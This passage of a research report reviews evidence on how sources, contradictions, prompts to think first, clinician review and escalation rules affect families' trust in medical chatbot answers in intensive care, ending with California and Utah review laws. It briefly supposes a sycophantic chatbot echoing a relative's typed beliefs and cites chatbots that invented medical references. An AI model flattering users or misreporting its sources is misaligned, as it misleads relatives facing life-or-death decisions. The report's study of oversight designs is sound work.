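| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources improved their judgment by making them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

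Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the comparison between the second and fourth rows is the most relevant to everyday use. Adding sources to an explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 2. Sources helped more when the answer had no explanation.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and participants opened at least one for only 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so opening one may not explain the whole difference.

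People report reading more than they do. In the 2023 experiment with medical questions, participants opened a link for about a third of the AI's answers but said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles as using the sources. One participant assumed the AI was right if the title of a link gave the same answer.

The links in Kim and colleagues' study all led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. They warn that this is not always the case, citing earlier work in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support and ChatGPT invented medical references. That work tested older systems, so it is a poor guide to how often current ones make these errors.

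A genuine source can also leave a relative's question unanswered. For example, a page about sepsis may support everything a chatbot told a woman about the condition in general, but it can't show whether that information applies to her father, whose kidneys were failing before he became infected.

Hospitals can choose the source a chatbot answers from. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, built a talking avatar that runs on GPT-4o and answers from hospital brochures. They showed 165 adults over 40 a video in which a relative asks it about delirium, a sudden state of confusion that can follow surgery. The participants imagined themselves as the relative and gave the avatar an average trust score of 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. This shows that they were fairly willing to trust it, but the study did not test whether they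 would trust right answers more than wrong ones.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with this kind of contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

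Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. Their result gives the idea some support, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. None of the right ones did, so they couldn't test whether highlighting a contradiction would make people reject right answers too. A contradiction about ventilator settings would be harder to notice than one about population figures, so highlighting might help readers of medical answers more.

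### Making the user think first

Another approach is to interrupt the user before she accepts an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such interruptions, which they called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. In a nutrition task with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoyed effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

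That AI was not a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues, reviewing more recent work, report that withholding the direct answer can reduce over-reliance on LLMs, but that the effects of such measures vary by task and user. A person who rejects more answers of every kind also becomes less over-reliant, so a drop in over-reliance does not by itself show that people are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

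Zhou and colleagues' own cards mildly interrupted participants. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds with a question about how important the risk was, and participants later wrote a short reflection. Among people who liked analytical thinking less, those who had seen the cards felt less confident about when to rely on an LLM than those who had not. As in the 2021 experiment, the people who most needed help may have benefited least.

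In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, 16 participants described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT. They opened sources more often than the people in the main experiment (64% against 26%), which weakly suggests that thinking aloud encourages checking. But a researcher was also observing them, and they were free to ask follow-up questions, so the gap may not be due to thinking aloud.

Checking sources also takes time. In the main experiment, people averaged 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. The extra minute is short compared with the wait for a doctor, but a tired caregiver may not want to spend it on every answer.

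Before answering a question from an ICU patient's relative, a chatbot could ask, "What have the doctors told you about this?" The relative could then compare the chatbot's answer with what the doctors said, and might notice that she doesn't know what they think. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with whatever she typed, so it would be safer for the app to hide her reply from the model until the model had written its answer. None of the experiments described here tested this.

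In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, a study of older people with cognitive impairment, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered features that keep users thinking. They interviewed 31 patients, and seven relatives and seven doctors who spoke for patients too impaired to be interviewed. They found that some apparent gains in safety or ease of use came from shifting mental effort onto caregivers. The relatives mainly described how the patients used AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about how caregivers judge answers to their own questions.

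### Which features help people tell answers apart

The table ranks the features by how strong the evidence is that they improve discrimination, not by how much they change overall trust.

| Rank | Feature | Evidence on discrimination | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate sources | People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones | General facts |
| 2 | Wording matched to the model's internal confidence | Readers became better at telling right from wrong | Exams and trivia |
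| 3 | Visible contradictions | People accepted fewer wrong answers; effect on right answers untested | General facts |
| 4 | First-person doubt placed at random | More correct final answers, but with an AI that was wrong half the time | Medical |
| 5 | Uncertainty scores and shading | No clear improvement in accepting or rejecting answers; better-aimed checks with scores for each step | Medical |
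| 6 | Prompts to think first | Less over-reliance, but no clear evidence of better discrimination | Mainly nutrition |
| 7 | Explanations | People accepted more right and more wrong answers | General facts |
| 8 | General disclaimers | Stronger versions lowered overall trust; discrimination not measured | Health |

Sources rank above matched wording because Kim and colleagues measured which answers people finally accepted, while Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident people were. The difference between the two is small, and a chatbot could use both. The top three features have the best evidence, but none of it comes specifically from medical questions. None of the experiments tested whether family caregivers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Boumans and colleagues came closest to the hospital setting by asking people to imagine being a relative, but measured only trust and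 ease of use.

The ranking might also differ for questions about a particular patient. Kim and colleagues' participants could check Brazil's population by opening a link, and a patient's relative could check what PEEP means the same way. But the relative can't find a web page that confirms her father's chances of recovery, so for that question an answer that states what information about him is missing is probably more useful than one with links.

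## Tools that bring the clinician into the conversation

A daughter can't learn from a web page whether her father's kidneys will recover, so she still has to find a clinician and ask, even if a chatbot gives her links or marks its answer as uncertain. A chatbot can do part of this work by drafting her questions, answering from her father's record, having a clinician check what it writes, or passing certain questions to the staff. These designs can lower c, the burden of asking, though most move some of it to the clinicians.

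### Questions for the ward round

A chatbot can turn an uncertain answer into a question for the doctors, as CareMap's Intention Prompter does when it lacks information. Suppose the chatbot has told the daughter that kidney failure from sepsis is often temporary. It would identify which facts about her father would show whether his is temporary, such as how much urine he is passing. Then it would write a question that a doctor can answer in a sentence or two, such as "Are his kidneys doing better than on Monday?" It should put the most important questions first.

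Naheed Ali, the Miami physician Tanatarova quotes, similarly suggests asking the chatbot for a range of possible causes, the warning signs and its sources, and taking the notes to a doctor.

The trial on Google's Health App and the experiment in *Directional AI Advice* suggest that chatbots help people prepare for a visit, but someone can feel prepared and still not ask.

People who use CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore, often send questions that the bot has worded for them. It serves cataract patients and the people who accompany them, called attendants. After each answer, it suggests three more questions, which the user can send with a tap. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) found that 736 of 1,992 messages (37%) were sent this way.

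Some of that tapping came from frustration. Attendants who couldn't find out when to come in for surgery tried one suggestion after another, and one tapped nine times. Tapping is also much easier than speaking up on a ward round in front of the whole team. A relative who is ashamed to ask might do better to give the list to a nurse beforehand.

A list of only the answers the chatbot flags as uncertain will miss the wrong answers it states confidently, so the list should also cover any decisions the family has to make.

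### Answers from the patient's record

A chatbot linked to the record usually works in two steps. Software first searches the record for notes and results that seem relevant to the question. It then gives these passages to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. If the daughter asks about noradrenaline, the software might find this morning's medication list, and the answer could mention that the doctors have halved the dose.

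Linking a chatbot to patients' records removes many errors and gaps that come from missing context. CataractBot's designers left out this link because they feared that a model might leak personal details (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024). In the later deployment, about 29% of the medical and logistical questions that got an "I don't know" reply were about the individual patient, such as what blood sugar level to maintain before surgery. The bot could have answered some of these with access to the patient's records.

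But the search may miss the important note, or the note may be out of date or ambiguous. The model can also leave out information in the record. Stanford University (2026) describes an AI-written hospital summary that failed to mention that a patient's nine-day course of antibiotic treatment had ended and that the remaining tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers judged that the summary posed no risk, but a relative who read it could easily have thought the doctors were still treating the infection.

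In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini summarised what had changed between two days' notes for each of 50 children in a cardiac ICU. Parents of other children with heart disease rated the summaries about 3.3 out of 4 for helpfulness, while cardiologists rated them 3.0 for helpfulness and similarly for completeness. The parents could see the original notes, but none had a medical background, so they could judge a summary's clarity better than its completeness.

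Han and colleagues gave the model only the doctors' assessments and plans, not the raw results. A chatbot that works this way repeats the doctors' interpretation, so its agreement with them is not a second opinion. Han and colleagues also warn that asking a model to describe changes could lead it to report a change when there was none, although they did not see this happen.

### A relative with someone else's data

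OpenAI's Health in ChatGPT, which can connect to a user's hospital records, leaves it to the user to consult a clinician after reading the answer.

A relative also has the problem that the records belong to someone else. An unconscious patient can't agree to share them, and a surrogate with the authority to decide about the patient's treatment may not know whether he would want a technology company to have his scans.

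*Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* describes a wife who collected passages from her husband's health portal, his radiology portal and her own notes in a Word document, then removed his name, address and contact details. She had ChatGPT turn the rest into a one-page summary for his clinicians, including how his symptoms had progressed. Removing a patient's name, address and contact details lowers the risk of identification, but a rare diagnosis combined with exact dates might still reveal who the patient is.

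California law gives some protection to medical information after a relative uploads it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a business that offers consumers software designed to maintain medical information must meet the same confidentiality standards as a health care provider. A product built to hold medical records fits that description better than a general chatbot into which someone pastes a scan report. The rule covers what the company does with the data and doesn't address whether the relative should have shared it.

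### A doctor checks the answer

CataractBot answers in about nine seconds, using material the hospital has approved, and marks the answer as unverified. For a medical question, the operating doctor then receives the question, the answer and basic facts about the patient, and clicks to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. The chatbot then either confirms the answer to the user or tells them to wait for a correction. The doctor can type a rough correction, which the software turns into a new answer. If the doctor doesn't reply within three hours, a second doctor also gets the question. A senior surgeon adds useful corrections to the approved material, so the chatbot is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

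The 49 patients and attendants in Ramjee and colleagues' pilot said they trusted the system because doctors and hospital staff verified the answers. They also felt less hesitant to ask questions than face to face. The later deployment ran for 24 weeks with 154 patients and 164 attendants, and the two groups asked roughly the same number of questions. Doctors marked 85% of the medical answers accurate and complete, and only about 1% of medical questions went unchecked.

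The main weakness for an ICU is that verification took 160 minutes on average, and the user had an unverified answer in the meantime. About half of the medical questions went to the second doctor. The delay matters little to someone asking a week before surgery whether coffee is allowed, but a surrogate might rely on a wrong answer in a family meeting that afternoon.

Whether an answer is confirmed also depends on which doctor reviews it. One doctor confirmed that a patient could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another corrected the same advice to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the approved material, so later users got conflicting answers. The 85% comes from the doctors' clicks, and a busy doctor can click "yes" without reading closely.

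### Drafts that a doctor revises

If a doctor revises a chatbot's answer before the family sees it, the family doesn't have to read an unverified answer. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, tested this with three invented cases of ICU patients near the end of life, each with five questions from the patient or family. Intensive care doctors answered the questions alone, GPT-5 answered them alone, and other intensive care doctors revised drafts by GPT-5. Fifteen doctors, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care rated the answers without knowing how each was produced.

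| Median rating (1 to 5) | Doctor alone | GPT-5 alone | Doctor revising a GPT-5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, according to doctors and nurses | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, according to doctors and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, according to the other raters | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The revised drafts scored significantly higher than the other answers on all three measures. GPT-5's own answers were the shortest, unlike most chatbot answers in earlier comparisons, and differences in length did not explain the ratings.

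However, the revised answers may have scored well simply because someone had gone over them a second time. To isolate the AI's contribution, the study would have needed a comparison group in which doctors revised other doctors' drafts. The raters also agreed poorly about medical validity, and none of them was a certified intensive care specialist. The gain was much larger for empathy than for validity, and the study did not test whether the answers would give families a more accurate idea of the prognosis.

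### Written updates for families

Hospitals could use the same method for daily updates. Most of the evidence that such updates help comes from updates written by people. Greenberg, Basapur and colleagues, in *Daily Written Care Summaries for Families of Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 252 ICU surrogates to usual communication, either alone or with a daily written explanation of each problem and its treatment. After one week the groups did not differ. After two weeks, when 109 surrogates were still answering the surveys, those who received updates were somewhat more satisfied, and their odds of having symptoms of anxiety were 0.16 times those of the other group, with a wide margin of error (0.03 to 0.82).

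The trial measured satisfaction and psychological symptoms, so it can't show whether surrogates understood the prognosis better. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled six trials of written information for ICU families. Families who received it had lower stress scores, but the effects on anxiety and depression were uncertain, and the guideline makes only a weak recommendation.

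An investigator from outside the care team wrote the updates in Greenberg and colleagues' trial, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Most wards have nobody free to do this. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Written Communication for Families of Intensive Care Unit Patients*, the registry entry for a follow-up pilot at the same Chicago hospital, names clinicians' writing time as the main barrier. In the pilot, AI wrote the updates and clinicians edited them. Syfrah (2025) lists 27 participants and a completion date in October 2025. To count as feasible, the method had to produce updates on at least 80% of ICU days and need less than five minutes of clinician editing on average. The entry gives no results.

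In a Dutch study, *Using AI to Enhance Family Communication in Intensive Care*, an LLM summarises formal conversations between doctors and families. The study has a target of 40 people and was still recruiting in May 2026. According to Syfrah, the outcomes include hallucinations, the time clinicians spend on documentation and family satisfaction.

### The reviewing load on a ward

Suppose an ICU has 20 patients, and ten of their families use a hospital chatbot. Each family asks six questions a day, the median number that parents in Hunter and colleagues' study asked in ten minutes. A quick look at an answer takes one minute, and a check against the record takes three. As in the CataractBot deployment, 15% of answers need a correction, which takes another 1.6 minutes. About 17% of the questions concern the prognosis, as in Hunter and colleagues' study. Editing a daily update takes the full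 five minutes that the Chicago pilot allowed.

| What clinicians review | Items a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| One update per patient | 20 | 100 minutes |
| Every chatbot answer, with a quick look | 60 | 74 minutes |
| Every chatbot answer, against the record | 60 | 194 minutes |
| Only answers about the prognosis, against the record | 10 | 32 minutes |

At 16 minutes per patient, doctors on this ward would spend about 320 minutes a day informing families. Checking every chatbot answer against the record would add 60% to that time, unless the answers replaced some of the conversations. A quick look takes much less time but may catch only obvious mistakes. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes two German-language trials that use a quick check like this before patients receive an AI-written summary.

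A ward that tries one of these designs should time the work rather than ask clinicians how long it takes. The Stanford summary with the missing antibiotic details came from a pilot in which 11 hospital doctors used AI drafts for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The doctors thought the drafts saved them more than ten minutes each, but computer logs showed they saved three minutes at most. They may have overestimated because revising a draft feels easier than writing one.

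### Passing questions to the staff

Reviewing only the most serious answers saves time, but the software then needs an escalation rule for what goes to the staff. CataractBot's rule for bringing in a second doctor depends on waiting time, so a question about coffee is escalated as fast as one about sudden pain. A rule can also depend on the topic, particular words or the model's confidence.

In an ICU, topic is probably the most useful basis for deciding which questions to pass to a clinician, because the staff already watch the patient for emergencies. The tool could pass on any question about survival, consent, resuscitation or stopping treatment. But people don't always ask such questions directly. A wife who types "Should I still book the cottage for June?" may be asking whether her husband will live, and software that looks for medical words would miss it.

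Every rule for alerting a clinician must balance missed questions against false alerts. In an invented example, three of the ward's 60 daily questions bear on a decision about life support, and each question a clinician receives takes three minutes. A narrow rule sends the clinician 90% of the life-support questions and 10% of the others, while a broad rule sends 99% and 30%.

| Over 30 days | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
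|---|---|---|
| Serious questions that reach the staff (of 90) | 81 | 89 |
| Serious questions missed | 9 | 1 |
| Ordinary questions that reach the staff (of 1,710) | 171 | 513 |
| Clinicians' time | 12.6 hours | 30.1 hours |

The broad rule catches eight more serious questions but requires about 2.2 extra hours of work for each one. That time is well spent if it keeps a surrogate from deciding about life support based on a wrong survival figure. However, 85% of the broad rule's alerts concern ordinary questions, and staff who get many needless alerts may stop reading them carefully. A missed question can also do more harm than it would without the rule, because a relative who knows that the chatbot passes serious questions on to staff may take their silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

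Staff complaints are an unreliable measure of how well a rule works. CataractBot's doctors and coordinators sent back or redirected about 6% of questions as wrongly sorted. The researchers examined 60 of these and found that the software had sorted all of them correctly. Doctors had passed easy medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to the coordinators.

People may also write less freely if they know clinicians will read their messages. In *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 dementia caregivers about a prototype that could share information about the caregivers' own wellbeing with clinicians. The caregivers wanted to control what was shared, and automatic sharing could have made them less candid. CataractBot's users, by contrast, found it easier to ask questions even though doctors read them. However, questions about eye drops are less personal than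 a caregiver's distress. An ICU chatbot could let relatives review and edit each message before it goes to clinicians.

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* in intensive care puts summaries of family meetings in its lowest risk tier, treating them as drafts for which clinicians remain responsible. That tier makes sense for a note in the hospital's files, but a summary that a surrogate will reread before deciding whether to continue life support seems to belong in a higher one.

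### Notice and review in law

California's AB 3030, signed in September 2024, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when they use generative AI to write or speak to them about their health, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Unreviewed messages must also explain how to reach a person, and in a chat the AI notice must stay visible throughout. *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024) summarises the law's scope, and AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* reproduces its text.

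The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills, or a chatbot like ChatGPT that a relative uses on her own. It mentions only communications to patients, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers an update addressed to a surrogate. State regulators can act against facilities and clinics that break the law, and the medical boards can act against physicians who do.

Unlike a disclaimer on every answer, this notice marks the messages that may not have had a clinician's review. But the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be, so a message without a notice may have had a thorough check or only a glance.

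Utah's draft of 24 November 2026 is stricter on this point, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft's definition of meaningful review, a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, and must have the power to change or reject it. A review doesn't count if the clinician is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the message properly. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete doesn't count either.

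The table uses both texts to classify designs that a hospital might adopt for messages about a patient's health. The classifications are inferences, since neither text names these designs.

| Design | Does California require a notice? | Would it count as meaningful review in Utah? |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician edits each message before it goes out | No | Yes, with enough time and information |
| The chatbot answers at once and a doctor confirms later | Yes, on the first answer | No |
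| A clinician checks a sample of the answers | Yes, on the rest | No |
| Each answer goes out unless a clinician stops it | Yes, unless a clinician has reviewed it | No |

The draft would require a temporary agreement with the state for any system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Utah already has such an agreement for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore. Before approving a pilot, the state also examines how the system hands emergencies over to people, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

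The draft would also require hospitals to state in writing, for each AI tool, when a clinician must review its output and who is told about failures. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The hospital and the developer would not get this protection, but it might reassure doctors who, like the Chinese oncologists, worry about liability for a chatbot's mistakes.

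It is less clear how Utah would treat a chatbot that only explains a patient's condition to relatives, because the draft sorts systems by whether they take clinical action. The scope of the state's existing duty to disclose AI is also unclear in some cases. McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* notes that it is often hard to tell where professional services begin and end, for example in care coordination. The new draft has no bill number yet, and Utah's AI office is still asking for comments.
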